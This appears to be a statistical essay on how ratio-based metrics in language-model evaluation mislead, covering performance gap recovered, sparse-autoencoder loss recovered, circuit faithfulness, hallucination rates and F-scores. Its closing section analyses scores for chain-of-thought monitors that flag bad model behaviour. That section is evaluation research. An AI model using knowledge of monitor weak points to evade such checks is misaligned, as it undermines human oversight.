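Reordering the answer options removes almost all the agreement that came from letter preference. Agreement for the smallest Pythia model drops from 99.8% to 23.0%, about what random guessing would give, while agreement for the largest Llama model hardly changes. The remaining agreement is about content, and accuracy sets a minimum for it. On the easier ARC questions with reordered options, Llama 2 70B was right 91.6% of the time without reasoning and 91.1% with it. The two runs therefore had to agree on at least 82.7%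 of questions, and they agreed on 89.2%.

The low R-squared of 0.025 was misleading too. Letter preference had inflated the weakest models' scores and hidden a link with accuracy that was already built into the metric. Normalisation can create a correlation or uncover one, and the jump from 0.025 to 0.740 doesn't show which happened. Removing the bias in another way, as the reordering did, helps distinguish the two cases.

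Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically reasons less faithfully, and they caution against measuring faithfulness by how often answers change. Both points seem right, whether the division or the agreement rate is at fault. The strength of the correlation deserves less weight, because only the Llama 2 models and FLAN-UL2 beat random guessing on all the benchmarks. The correlation therefore largely reflects the difference between models that could do the tasks and models that couldn't.

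The choice of test has a large effect on how faithful a model's reasoning appears. Zaman and Srivastava (*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, 2025) compared three tests on small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The first plants a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checks whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the hint. By this standard, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful. The second replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The third makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, the unlearning test found at least one faithful step in half or more of the cases it could examine, all of which the hint test had marked as unfaithful.

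Zaman and Srivastava also measured the chance that at least one of several attempts mentions the hint. For the Gemma model, this rose to almost 90% with 16 attempts when the hint came from the professor. They take the rise as a sign that much of the reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful. But this chance would rise with more attempts even if the model rarely mentioned the hint. If a model mentions the hint in 10% of attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. The rise shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, which the rate per attempt already showed.

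### Performance gap recovered

A gap-recovered score has a gap between two references as its denominator:

score = (result − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

A result equal to the low reference scores 0%, and one equal to the high reference scores 100%. A well-known example comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, which studies whether a weak model can teach a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, including the wrong ones. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

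Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a score called performance gap recovered (PGR) in 2023. Its low reference is the weak teacher's accuracy. Its high reference, or strong ceiling, is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. PGR is the share of the gap between these two accuracies that the strong model closes when it learns from the weak teacher.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used PGR to test a two-stage training method. First, the weak model answers each question ten times, and the strong model trains only on questions where those answers mostly agree. Then the improved strong model answers the discarded questions, and its more consistent answers go into the training set for a final round of training.

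In one experiment, DeepSeek 7B Chat taught DeepSeek 67B Base to solve problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The teacher's accuracy was 11.4% and the strong ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 percentage points, so each point of accuracy adds 12.2 points (100/8.2) of performance gap recovered (PGR). Ordinary weak-to-strong training reached 16.8% accuracy (PGR 65.9%). The first stage of the new method reached 21.2% (PGR 119.5%), the second stage 21.8% (PGR 126.8%), and an extra round 22.4% (PGR 134.1%).

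PGR can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is another trained model. A student can beat it if the student learns from better-chosen examples, or if the ceiling model happens to do badly on the test. PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. This happened in another of Shi and colleagues' experiments, where the models answered without step-by-step reasoning and PGR was −5.9%.

The same gain in accuracy can change PGR by different amounts in different experiments, so ranking results by PGR can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The table compares ordinary weak-to-strong training with the best result from the two-stage method. GSM8K is a set of school-level mathematics problems.

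| Models and benchmark | Gap between references | Gain in accuracy | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 27.3 points | 10.6 points | 38.7 points |
| Llama 3, MATH | 9.4 points | 8.0 points | 85.1 points |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 5.6 points | 6.3 points | 113.3 points |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8.2 points | 5.0 points | 61.0 points |

The method raised accuracy most for DeepSeek on GSM8K, but that experiment has the smallest gain in PGR because its performance gap is about three to five times as wide as those in the other experiments. Someone who looked only at PGR might conclude that the method works best for Llama 3 on the same benchmark.

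PGR can even rank a better model below a worse one. Shi and colleagues also used a weak Qwen model, with 83.8% accuracy on science questions, to teach two larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter student reached 87.9%, a PGR of 66.1%, and the 14-billion-parameter student reached 89.7%, a PGR of 60.8%. The larger student's PGR was lower because its ceiling was higher, at 93.5% against 90.0%. This means that the larger student fell further short of its potential, not that it learned less from its teacher.

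The references can also move as training data increases. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li et al., 2025) studied a mathematical model of weak-to-strong training, using prediction error instead of accuracy, and found that PGR can fall as the teacher gets more correctly labelled examples. For example, if the teacher's error is 10, the student's is 4 and the ceiling model's is 1, the student has closed 6 of the 9 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 67%. With more labels, the three errors might be 5, 3 and 1. The student has improved, but its PGR has fallen to 2/4, or 50%, because the teacher has improved more.

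### Small gaps and noisy references

On a test of 500 questions, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.2 points. In the DeepSeek experiment on MATH, the gap between the baseline and the ceiling model was 8.2 points, so one more correct answer raises the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) by 2.4 points. The baseline and ceiling scores come from the same test, so errors in them also affect PGR. The first-stage student had a PGR of 119.5%. If the ceiling model had answered ten more questions correctly, the gap would have been 10.2 points and the student's PGR would have been 96%.

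Shi and colleagues recognised that small gaps could make their results unreliable, so they repeated the DeepSeek evaluation on the larger MATH test set of about 5,000 questions. The first-stage student's PGR dropped from 119.5% to 98.5%. They attribute the slightly lower scores on this set to the weak model's lower accuracy, which was 9.3% instead of 11.4%, but changing that accuracy alone reduces the student's PGR only to 115.6%. The student's lower accuracy then reduces it to 103.5%, and the higher ceiling accounts for the rest.

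The best second-stage student's result also fell on the larger test, from 126.8% to 107.2%. It was the best of 13 versions on the 500 questions, and the best of several noisy results is probably partly due to luck. The larger test still supports the claim that the method can close roughly the whole gap, but gives much less reason to think the student exceeded the ceiling by a wide margin.

A confidence interval for PGR has to allow for errors in both the numerator and the denominator. The usual method is Fieller's, which *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains for researchers in psychology and neuroscience. Let y be the measured numerator, x the measured denominator and ρ a candidate value for the true ratio. If ρ is correct, y − ρx should be no further from zero than measurement error would produce. Fieller's interval contains every value of ρ that passes this test.

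Let sy² and sx² be the variances of the errors in y and x, and let sxy be their covariance. The error in y − ρx has variance sy² − 2ρ·sxy + ρ²·sx². For a 95% interval with large samples, t is 1.96, and ρ passes if

(y − ρx)² ≤ t²(sy² − 2ρ·sxy + ρ²·sx²)

Solving for ρ gives the two ends of the interval:

ρ = [xy − t²·sxy ± √((xy − t²·sxy)² − (x² − t²·sx²)(y² − t²·sy²))] / (x² − t²·sx²)

For PGR, y is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, and x is the ceiling accuracy minus the teacher's. Both subtract the teacher's accuracy, so the covariance is not zero. If the errors in the three accuracies are independent, the covariance equals the variance of the error in the teacher's accuracy.

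For the first-stage DeepSeek student, with x = 8.2 and y = 9.8, the formula gives a 95% interval from about 66% to 240%. Treating both references as exact would give an interval from 76% to 163%, which is much too narrow. On the larger test set, Fieller's interval shrinks to between 85% and 114%. These figures are rough. The models answered the same questions, so their errors are probably correlated, which would usually narrow the intervals. The figures also leave out the variation from retraining the models, which would widen them.

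The formula gives a bounded interval only if the gap is significantly different from zero, because otherwise its denominator, x² − t²·sx², is not positive. A gap that isn't significant could be tiny, which would make the ratio enormous, and if the gap could have either sign, so could the ratio. Fieller's method then rules out only a limited range of ratios, or none at all. The Llama 3 experiment on GSM8K avoided this problem because it had a gap of 5.6 points and used 1,319 questions. With 400 questions and the same accuracies, the interval would have been unbounded if the errors were independent.

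Franz notes that a better formula can't fix this, because any method that always gives a finite interval can fall far short of its stated confidence level unless the true ratio is guaranteed to be bounded. Reporting ratios only when their intervals are finite doesn't help, since those intervals can also fall far short of their stated confidence level. When the gap is that uncertain, it makes more sense to report the difference between the student and the teacher, which requires no division. Shi and colleagues publish all the accuracies alongside the PGRs, so readers can calculate this difference themselves.

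### Loss recovered and a very poor reference

A very large gap has the opposite effect and makes different results look alike. One example is "loss recovered", a common score for sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these small networks to describe what is happening inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations (the numbers passed from layer to layer) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as comparative adjectives or medical vocabulary.

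To test how much information this description keeps, researchers turn the features back into activations, put those into the language model in place of the originals, and measure how well it predicts the next word or word fragment. A lower loss means better predictions. The high reference is the unmodified model, and the low reference is usually zero ablation, which replaces the activations with zeros:

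loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with the autoencoder) / (loss with zeros − loss of the unmodified model)

This equals one minus the loss that the autoencoder adds, divided by the loss that zero ablation adds. Replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros can ruin a model's predictions, so the divisor can be very large. Suppose an unmodified model has a loss of 2.0, and compare two autoencoders using two possible references:

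| | Loss | Added loss | Recovered, if the reference loss is 12.0 | Recovered, if the reference loss is 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder P | 2.2 | 0.2 | 98% | 90% |
| Autoencoder Q | 2.6 | 0.6 | 94% | 70% |

Q adds three times as much loss as P under either reference. Their scores are 4 points apart with the poor reference, where both look excellent, and 20 points apart with the milder one. The order doesn't change, because every autoencoder for the same layer of the same model has the same denominator. The poor reference can therefore make scores look stable across these autoencoders, though it can't create a correlation among them.

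Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, used loss recovered, with a zero-ablation reference, to study how much data autoencoders need. They trained them on activations from 5 million, 25 million, 50 million or 500 million tokens. They also varied the design and two ways of selecting the data, and scored the results with a standard set of tests. One of their tables covers 42 autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These are the ranges of some of the scores:

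| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.939 | 0.997 |
| Absorption score (higher means that fewer concepts leak into other features) | 0.482 | 0.902 |
| Automated interpretability (how well a written description predicts when a feature is active) | 0.648 | 0.846 |
| Unlearning (how well switching off features removes chosen knowledge) | 0.006 | 0.225 |
| Average number of active features | 83 | 1,987 |

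Loss recovered barely changes across the autoencoders, while the absorption score almost doubles and the number of active features varies 24-fold. The reference could explain part of this contrast. The share of loss not recovered is 0.061 for the lowest-scoring autoencoder and 0.003 for the highest. Since the denominator is the same for both, the lowest-scoring one adds about 20 times as much loss to the model. This difference is hard to see in the scores themselves, which are 0.939 and 0.997.

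The tables don't include raw losses, so readers can't tell how large the zero-ablation gap is or how the scores would look with a milder reference. A different reference might not make loss recovered resemble the other measures anyway, because they test different things. In one design, for example, the autoencoder trained on 5 million randomly selected tokens had a higher absorption score than the one trained on 500 million (0.902 against 0.788) but slightly lower loss recovered (0.995 against 0.997). Rescaling loss recovered can't reverse that order, so the two measures would still disagree.

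The compressed scale does affect one of the paper's conclusions. Ghosh and colleagues say that autoencoders learn most of what they need for reconstruction early, and that training on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million leaves only a modest gap. Two versions of an autoencoder with about 16,000 features scored 0.979 and 0.985 on loss recovered when trained on 5 million tokens, and 0.987 and 0.992 when trained on 500 million. The versions trained on 5 million tokens therefore added about 1.6 and 1.9 times as much loss. With 50 million tokens, the scores were 0.985 and 0.990, and the added loss was only about 15% and 25% higher than with 500 million. The claim is therefore fairly accurate for 50 million tokens, but "modest" understates the gap at 5 million.

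The denominator also changes between language models. For Pythia-160M, a smaller model, one set of autoencoders had loss recovered between 0.853 and 0.980, a wider range than for Gemma. These autoencoders may have been worse, or zero ablation may have done less damage to the smaller model. Readers could tell which if they had the loss with zeros, the loss with the autoencoder and the loss of the unmodified model.

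### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

Ablation can also affect the numerator, as it does in research on circuits. A circuit is a part of a language model that researchers believe is responsible for a particular task. To test a proposed circuit, they disable the rest of the model and measure how much of the original performance remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, which is unrelated to whether a model's written reasoning is faithful.

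Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this kind of score. One of their cases is a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The strength of its preference is the logit difference, which subtracts the model's internal score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The circuit's score is

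logit difference recovered = (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference of the full model)

The way researchers disable the rest of the model affects the numerator but not the denominator. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and the circuit alone gives 3.6 under one kind of ablation and 2.4 under another, the same circuit scores 90% with the first and 60% with the second. It could also score above 100% if the disabled parts had been pushing the full model towards the wrong name.

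There are several ways to disable a component. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, which may be unlike anything the rest of the model normally receives. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output from a different prompt, such as one with other names. Averaging over similar sentences removes information about which names appear but keeps what the sentences have in common, including their grammar, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit may also have to make up for lost general language processing, which is harder.

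Researchers also choose whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only on certain connections, and at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They report that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such choices, even seemingly insignificant ones, and conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. A circuit that scores 90% in one study may therefore be no better than one that scores 60% in another. To compare them, researchers would need to test both with the same ablation, chosen to match what they claim the circuits do.

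## Rates whose denominator changes with the model

The tested model's own answers determine the denominator of a conditional rate, whereas researchers choose the references in a gap-recovered score. A conditional rate includes only cases that depend on the model's behaviour, such as the questions it failed to answer correctly. Two models that make the same number of errors can therefore have different rates because their denominators differ. Computing F1 or robustness only on valid outputs involves a similar selection.

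Hallucination rates are the most common example. In these evaluations, a hallucination is a false answer that the model presents as true when it could have abstained.

### Dividing by the questions a model didn't get right

For the first version of the benchmark, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated agent to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). A partially correct answer is accurate but not detailed enough, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. The hallucination rate is

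hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator contains every question that the model did not answer fully correctly, so the rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, divided by one minus accuracy.

Suppose two models each give wrong answers to 30% of the questions. The first has an accuracy of 40%, so its hallucination rate is 30/60, or 50%. The second has an accuracy of 60%, so its rate is 30/40, or 75%. The second model answers more questions correctly and makes the same number of errors, but it looks much worse because it abstains less often, which makes its denominator smaller.

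A model can also make fewer errors without lowering its hallucination rate. If accuracy rises from 20% to 40% while wrong answers fall from 48% to 36% of questions, the hallucination rate is 60% both times. Jackson and colleagues report that larger models are more accurate but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Larger models may still give fewer wrong answers, because a more accurate model has to reduce its wrong answers just to keep the same rate.

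Yule's point that a ratio can be more basic than the raw counts also applies here. A model's basic tendency may be to guess on a fixed fraction of the questions it can't answer. If so, the hallucination rate measures this tendency directly, and the share of wrong answers falls as accuracy rises only because the model has fewer questions to guess on.

The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model. Suppose a test has 60 "tempting" questions, on which a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one 80% of the time, and 40 others, on which it does so 20% of the time. A weak model that knows none of the answers gives 48 + 8 = 56 wrong answers, for a rate of 56%. A stronger model that knows the 40 less tempting ones gives 48 wrong answers to the remaining 60, for a rate of 80%, even though both models behave identically on any question they can't answer. An evaluator could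 detect this by comparing them only on the 60 questions that neither got right, where both have a rate of 80%.

### Three denominators

Other evaluations divide wrong answers by the number of questions attempted, or by all questions. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take two invented models, with no partially correct answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
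| Abstained | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 37.5% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 30% |

Model A looks worse on the first rate and better on the other two. All three are correct answers to different questions:

- Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. This matters to a developer who wants the model to hand such questions over to a search tool.
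- Dividing by the questions attempted shows how likely an answer is to be wrong, which is what someone reading an answer needs to know.
- Dividing by all questions shows how many wrong answers a given workload will produce. A company that has to pay for each mistake would want this figure.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) contains a real case of such a reversal. The study asked 25 models to describe randomly chosen people, paintings, businesses and other subjects, and checked whether each response matched the subject. The mismatch rate, which excludes abstentions from the denominator, is 49.6% for GPT-oss-20b and 43.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which makes Llama look better. But GPT-oss-20b abstained on 55.9% of the questions and Llama on 31.2%, so GPT-oss-20b gave mismatched responses to 21.8% of all questions and Llama to 30.0%.

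A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts by attempting very few. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia et al., 2026) compares ways of teaching models to abstain. One is self-consistency, in which the model abstains if several sampled answers disagree. On trivia questions, this method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the questions it attempted from 57.8% to 89.6%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.5% to 14.8%.

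Altinisik and colleagues also measure how much of the original model's knowledge survives retraining. They treat a question as known if the original model answered it correctly, and as lost if the retrained model then declines to answer it. Self-consistency kept only 26.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's known questions. One version of their own method kept 85.7%, although a smaller share of the answers it attempted were correct (78.5%). The measure works only for comparing versions of the same model, and it counts the original model's lucky guesses as knowledge.

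### Recovering the wrong answers

Readers can often convert a conditional rate to a share of all questions. For AA-Omniscience, multiplying the hallucination rate by one minus accuracy gives the share answered wrongly. The table shows this calculation for four models from 2025. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the other figures come from Jackson and colleagues. The last column excludes partially correct answers.

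| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is three times Haiku's, and GPT-5 gives more than twice as many wrong answers. But when the models answer, they are wrong about equally often. Haiku's rate is low because it abstains more often, so the rate doesn't show that its answers are trustworthy.

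GPT-5 and Grok 4 have the same accuracy, so their hallucination rates have the same denominator, and the gap between the rates reflects a difference in wrong answers. The hallucination rate is safest for comparing models with equal accuracy.

The benchmark's net score (correct minus wrong) has a fixed denominator because it divides by all questions. However, as Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and placed 4th of the 36 models. It would also have placed first on hallucination rate, with 0%. No tested model came close to abstaining on everything, since the lowest attempt rate was 42% and the next lowest was 65%.

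They suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. The abstaining model would still score 0, but the four models in the table would score between about 5 and 21. The change would also encourage more guessing, because a guess would raise the expected score if it had more than a one-in-three chance of being right, instead of one in two.

### Current results

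A model that abstained on every question would no longer rank high. Artificial Analysis launched the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

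Fable 5.1's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku also answered 22% of its questions wrongly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Although the question sets differ and the models can't be compared directly, the figures show how much accuracy can affect the rate. This effect also helps explain how the earlier Claude Fable 5 could come first on accuracy and 15th on the non-hallucination rate.

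Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that its accuracy is about 59% and that it answered only 5% of questions wrongly. It therefore beats Fable 5.1 on all three hallucination rates, and changing the denominator would not reverse the ranking.

A model that declined almost every question has probably appeared on the leaderboard since 2025. Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on an earlier board that used the original questions, so at most 1% of its responses were wrong answers. A model that small is unlikely to know many expert-level facts, so it presumably declined most of the questions.

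The conditional rate is also part of a larger composite, the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If the index uses both figures without rescaling them, a model with 68% correct, 22% wrong and 10% abstained gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 1.6 for its hallucination rate, or 8.4 in total. If the model then answers correctly the 10% on which it had abstained, its accuracy rises to 78%. But all its remaining failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100% and its total falls to 7.8. A lower score for a model that gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones is hard to justify in an index of capability.

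### The SimpleQA-style F-score

Another way to handle abstentions is to combine two accuracies, one over all questions and one over attempted questions. SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, popularised this approach. Siddiqui, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, use a version with c correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers. Overall accuracy is c/(c + i + a) and accuracy on attempted questions is c/(c + i). The F-score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

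F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

Each wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention does. Models A and B above score 67% and 27%. A model that always abstains scores 0, which is now the worst possible score instead of a respectable one.

Models that behave differently can still get the same F-score, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. A model with 40 correct and 60 wrong answers scores 80/200, or 40%. A model with 30 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 50 abstentions scores 60/150, also 40%, although it gives a third as many wrong answers.

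The F-score also rewards weak models for guessing. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability q of being right adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever q is more than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right, and a model with an F-score of 7% gains whenever it has more than a 3.5% chance.

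This matters when researchers use the F-score to measure whether they have reduced hallucinations. Siddiqui and colleagues trained soft prompts, short sequences of learned numbers placed before a question, to make two models more reliable. In eight of ten comparisons, the soft prompts reduced the share of wrong answers. But for Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, wrong answers rose from 90.7% to 92.0% while abstentions fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. The F-score still improved, from 6.8% to 7.4%, because correct answers rose from 6.7% to 7.3%. These changes are small enough to be noise on 500 questions, but even if they were real, the F-score would rise despite the increase in wrong answers.

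### Shares that sum to one

Dividing by all questions keeps the denominator fixed, but the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers still depend on each other. They add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one of the others must fall.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if the shares are interchangeable, meaning that they all have the same variance s² and every pair has the same correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. With k shares, there are k variances and k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Because the shares always sum to one, the variance of their sum is zero:

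k·s² + k(k − 1)·r·s² = 0

r = −1/(k − 1)

When two shares add up to 1, their correlation is −1, because one is whatever the other leaves. With three interchangeable shares, the correlation between any two is −0.5. A correlation of −0.5 between accuracy and abstention across models would therefore not by itself show that knowledgeable models are less cautious, because the shares of correct, incorrect and abstained answers would give the same result if they were interchangeable.

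Real shares rarely have equal variances. With three shares, the standard deviations alone determine every correlation. For correct and wrong answers,

r = (Sa² − Sc² − Sw²) / (2·Sc·Sw)

where Sc, Sw and Sa are the standard deviations of the correct, wrong and abstained shares. If abstention varies enough, the correlation between correct and wrong answers becomes positive. This happens in the table of four models from 2025, where it is about 0.8 (counting partially correct answers as abstentions). Haiku answered far fewer questions than the others, so it had both the fewest correct and the fewest wrong answers. Four hand-picked models say little about models in general, but the example shows that neither zero nor −0.5 is always the right standard of comparison.

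The statistician John Aitchison developed a way of analysing such data in the 1980s. He argued that shares of a whole show only the relative sizes of the parts, so analysts should work with the logarithms of ratios between parts. The log-ratio of correct to wrong answers is ln(60/20) = 1.10 for model A and ln(20/30) = −0.41 for model B. Unlike a share, a log-ratio can take any value, and it doesn't change if the evaluator drops the abstentions and rescales the other two shares.

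In this framework, two of the hallucination rates are log-ratios in another form. The share of attempted answers that are wrong depends only on the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Among questions the model doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly depends only on the ratio of wrong answers to abstentions, if no answers are partially correct. Together, the two rates determine the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so an evaluator needs to report both to describe the full split.

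Two log-ratios that share a part, such as correct/wrong and abstained/wrong, can correlate because of that shared part, as Pearson's bone ratios did. A log-ratio that includes abstentions is also undefined if a model never abstains, and unstable if it rarely does. In Robertson and colleagues' results, GPT-4.1 abstained on five of 1,500 questions (0.33%) and GPT-4.1 mini on six (0.40%). On a log scale, that gap is as large as the gap between 10% and 12%. For a handful of models, a table of the correct, wrong and abstained shares is usually clearer.

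### When the definitions agree

The choice of formula doesn't always matter. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested whether models invent fewer authors for well-known papers. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 academic papers and asked for the authors. For each response, they counted the names that matched the true list (M), the invented names (H) and the true authors that the model left out (U). They then calculated three hallucination rates:

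| Definition | M = 3, H = 2, U = 2 | M = 3, H = 5, U = 0 | M = 0, H = 5, U = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus matches divided by the length of the longer list | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Errors (H + U) divided by all distinct names | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Harmonic mean of the invented share and the omitted share | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The denominators depend on how many names the model writes, and the definitions can give completely different rates, as the middle column shows. But across GPT-4o's responses, the pairwise correlations between the three rates were 0.982, 0.984 and 0.997. The main finding also held under all three definitions. For computer science papers, the rank correlation between citations and GPT-4o's hallucination rate was −0.478, −0.476 or −0.471, depending on the definition.

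The three definitions agree partly because they all give exactly 1 when a model gets no names right. GPT-4o's average rate was 0.91 on the second definition, so complete failures must have been common. The definitions might disagree more on a test with more partly correct lists. The link with citations is still convincing, because the citation count doesn't appear in any of the formulas and the effect is large. On the second definition, all three models had rates above 0.98 for papers with at most two citations and between 0.17 and 0.36 for the most cited papers. Zhong and colleagues also found almost the same trend when they measured invented and omitted names separately.

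The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no option to abstain. This removes the main reason for the disagreements in AA-Omniscience, but it also means the study can't show how many of the invented names the models would have withheld if they could abstain.

In the same study, hallucination rates were lower for papers with more authors. Zhong and colleagues found that models pad short author lists, so the lower rates may not mean that models remember large teams better. For papers with one author, models wrote an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were invented. For papers with 11 or more authors, they wrote 10.0 names, of which 7.0 were invented. The number of invented names tripled, but the number per true author fell from 2.3 to 0.4.

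## Products and geometric means

Evaluators multiply scores to penalise imbalance, since a product of rates cannot exceed its lowest factor. But a product can stay level while both of its components change greatly, and it can also vary with one component regardless of the other.

### When the parts cancel

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so

Var(log AB) = Var(log A) + Var(log B) + 2·Cov(log A, log B)

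Suppose a monitor, a program that checks a model's work for bad behaviour, flags 90% of bad runs and clears 60% of good ones. After someone rewrites its instructions, it flags 60% of bad runs and clears 90% of good ones. The product of the two rates is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 both before and after the change. Across the two versions, the natural logarithm of each rate has a variance of 0.041. The logarithms change by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their covariance is −0.041, and the variance of the product's logarithm is 0.041 + 0.041 − 2 × 0.041 = 0.

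In practice the two versions are very different. On 100 bad runs and 900 good ones, the first misses 10 bad runs and raises 360 false alarms, while the second misses 40 and raises 90. Anyone choosing between them needs to know both the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

Changes in two components largely cancel out in their product only if the components have a strong negative correlation. If the logarithms of both components have variance s² and their correlation is r, the logarithm of the product has variance 2s²(1 + r), which is smaller than s² only when r is below −0.5. When the components are uncorrelated, the product varies more than either of them. A product that stays steady while its components change is therefore a sign of a trade-off, such as the one caused by raising a monitor's threshold for flagging.

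### When one part does all the work

If one component barely varies, the product mostly repeats the other. For unrelated components, the correlation between log AB and log B is

r = SB / √(SA² + SB²)

where SA and SB are the standard deviations of log A and log B. If SB is five times SA, the correlation is 0.98, and a ranking by the product will be close to a ranking by B alone. This can happen even if A matters just as much as B to the people using the score.

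The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product. Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, and it halves every difference on the log scale. For example, a product of 0.25 becomes a geometric mean of 0.5, and a product of 0.64 becomes 0.8. The variance identity applies in the same way.

### Scoring a monitor: g-mean²

In 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI used a product of this kind to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect some property of a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought. They called the score g-mean², the square of a geometric mean. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, describe the simple version:

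g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The usual alternative is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) argues for the geometric mean because it separates monitorability from how often the model misbehaves. A monitor that flags every run has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of bad runs. Its F1 score is 0.18 if 10% of runs are bad, 0.67 if half are, and 0.999 if 99.8% are. Its true negative rate is always zero, so its g-mean² is also zero.

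The product deals well with these constant policies, but not with guessing:

| Monitor | True positive rate | True negative rate | g-mean² | Sum of the rates minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every run | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags no runs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags half the runs at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Catches a fifth of bad runs, with no false alarms | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
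| Catches 60% of bad runs and clears 60% of good ones | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

A coin flip scores 0.25, higher than a monitor whose flags are all correct. The last column, Youden's index, is zero for any monitor whose flags don't depend on the evidence.

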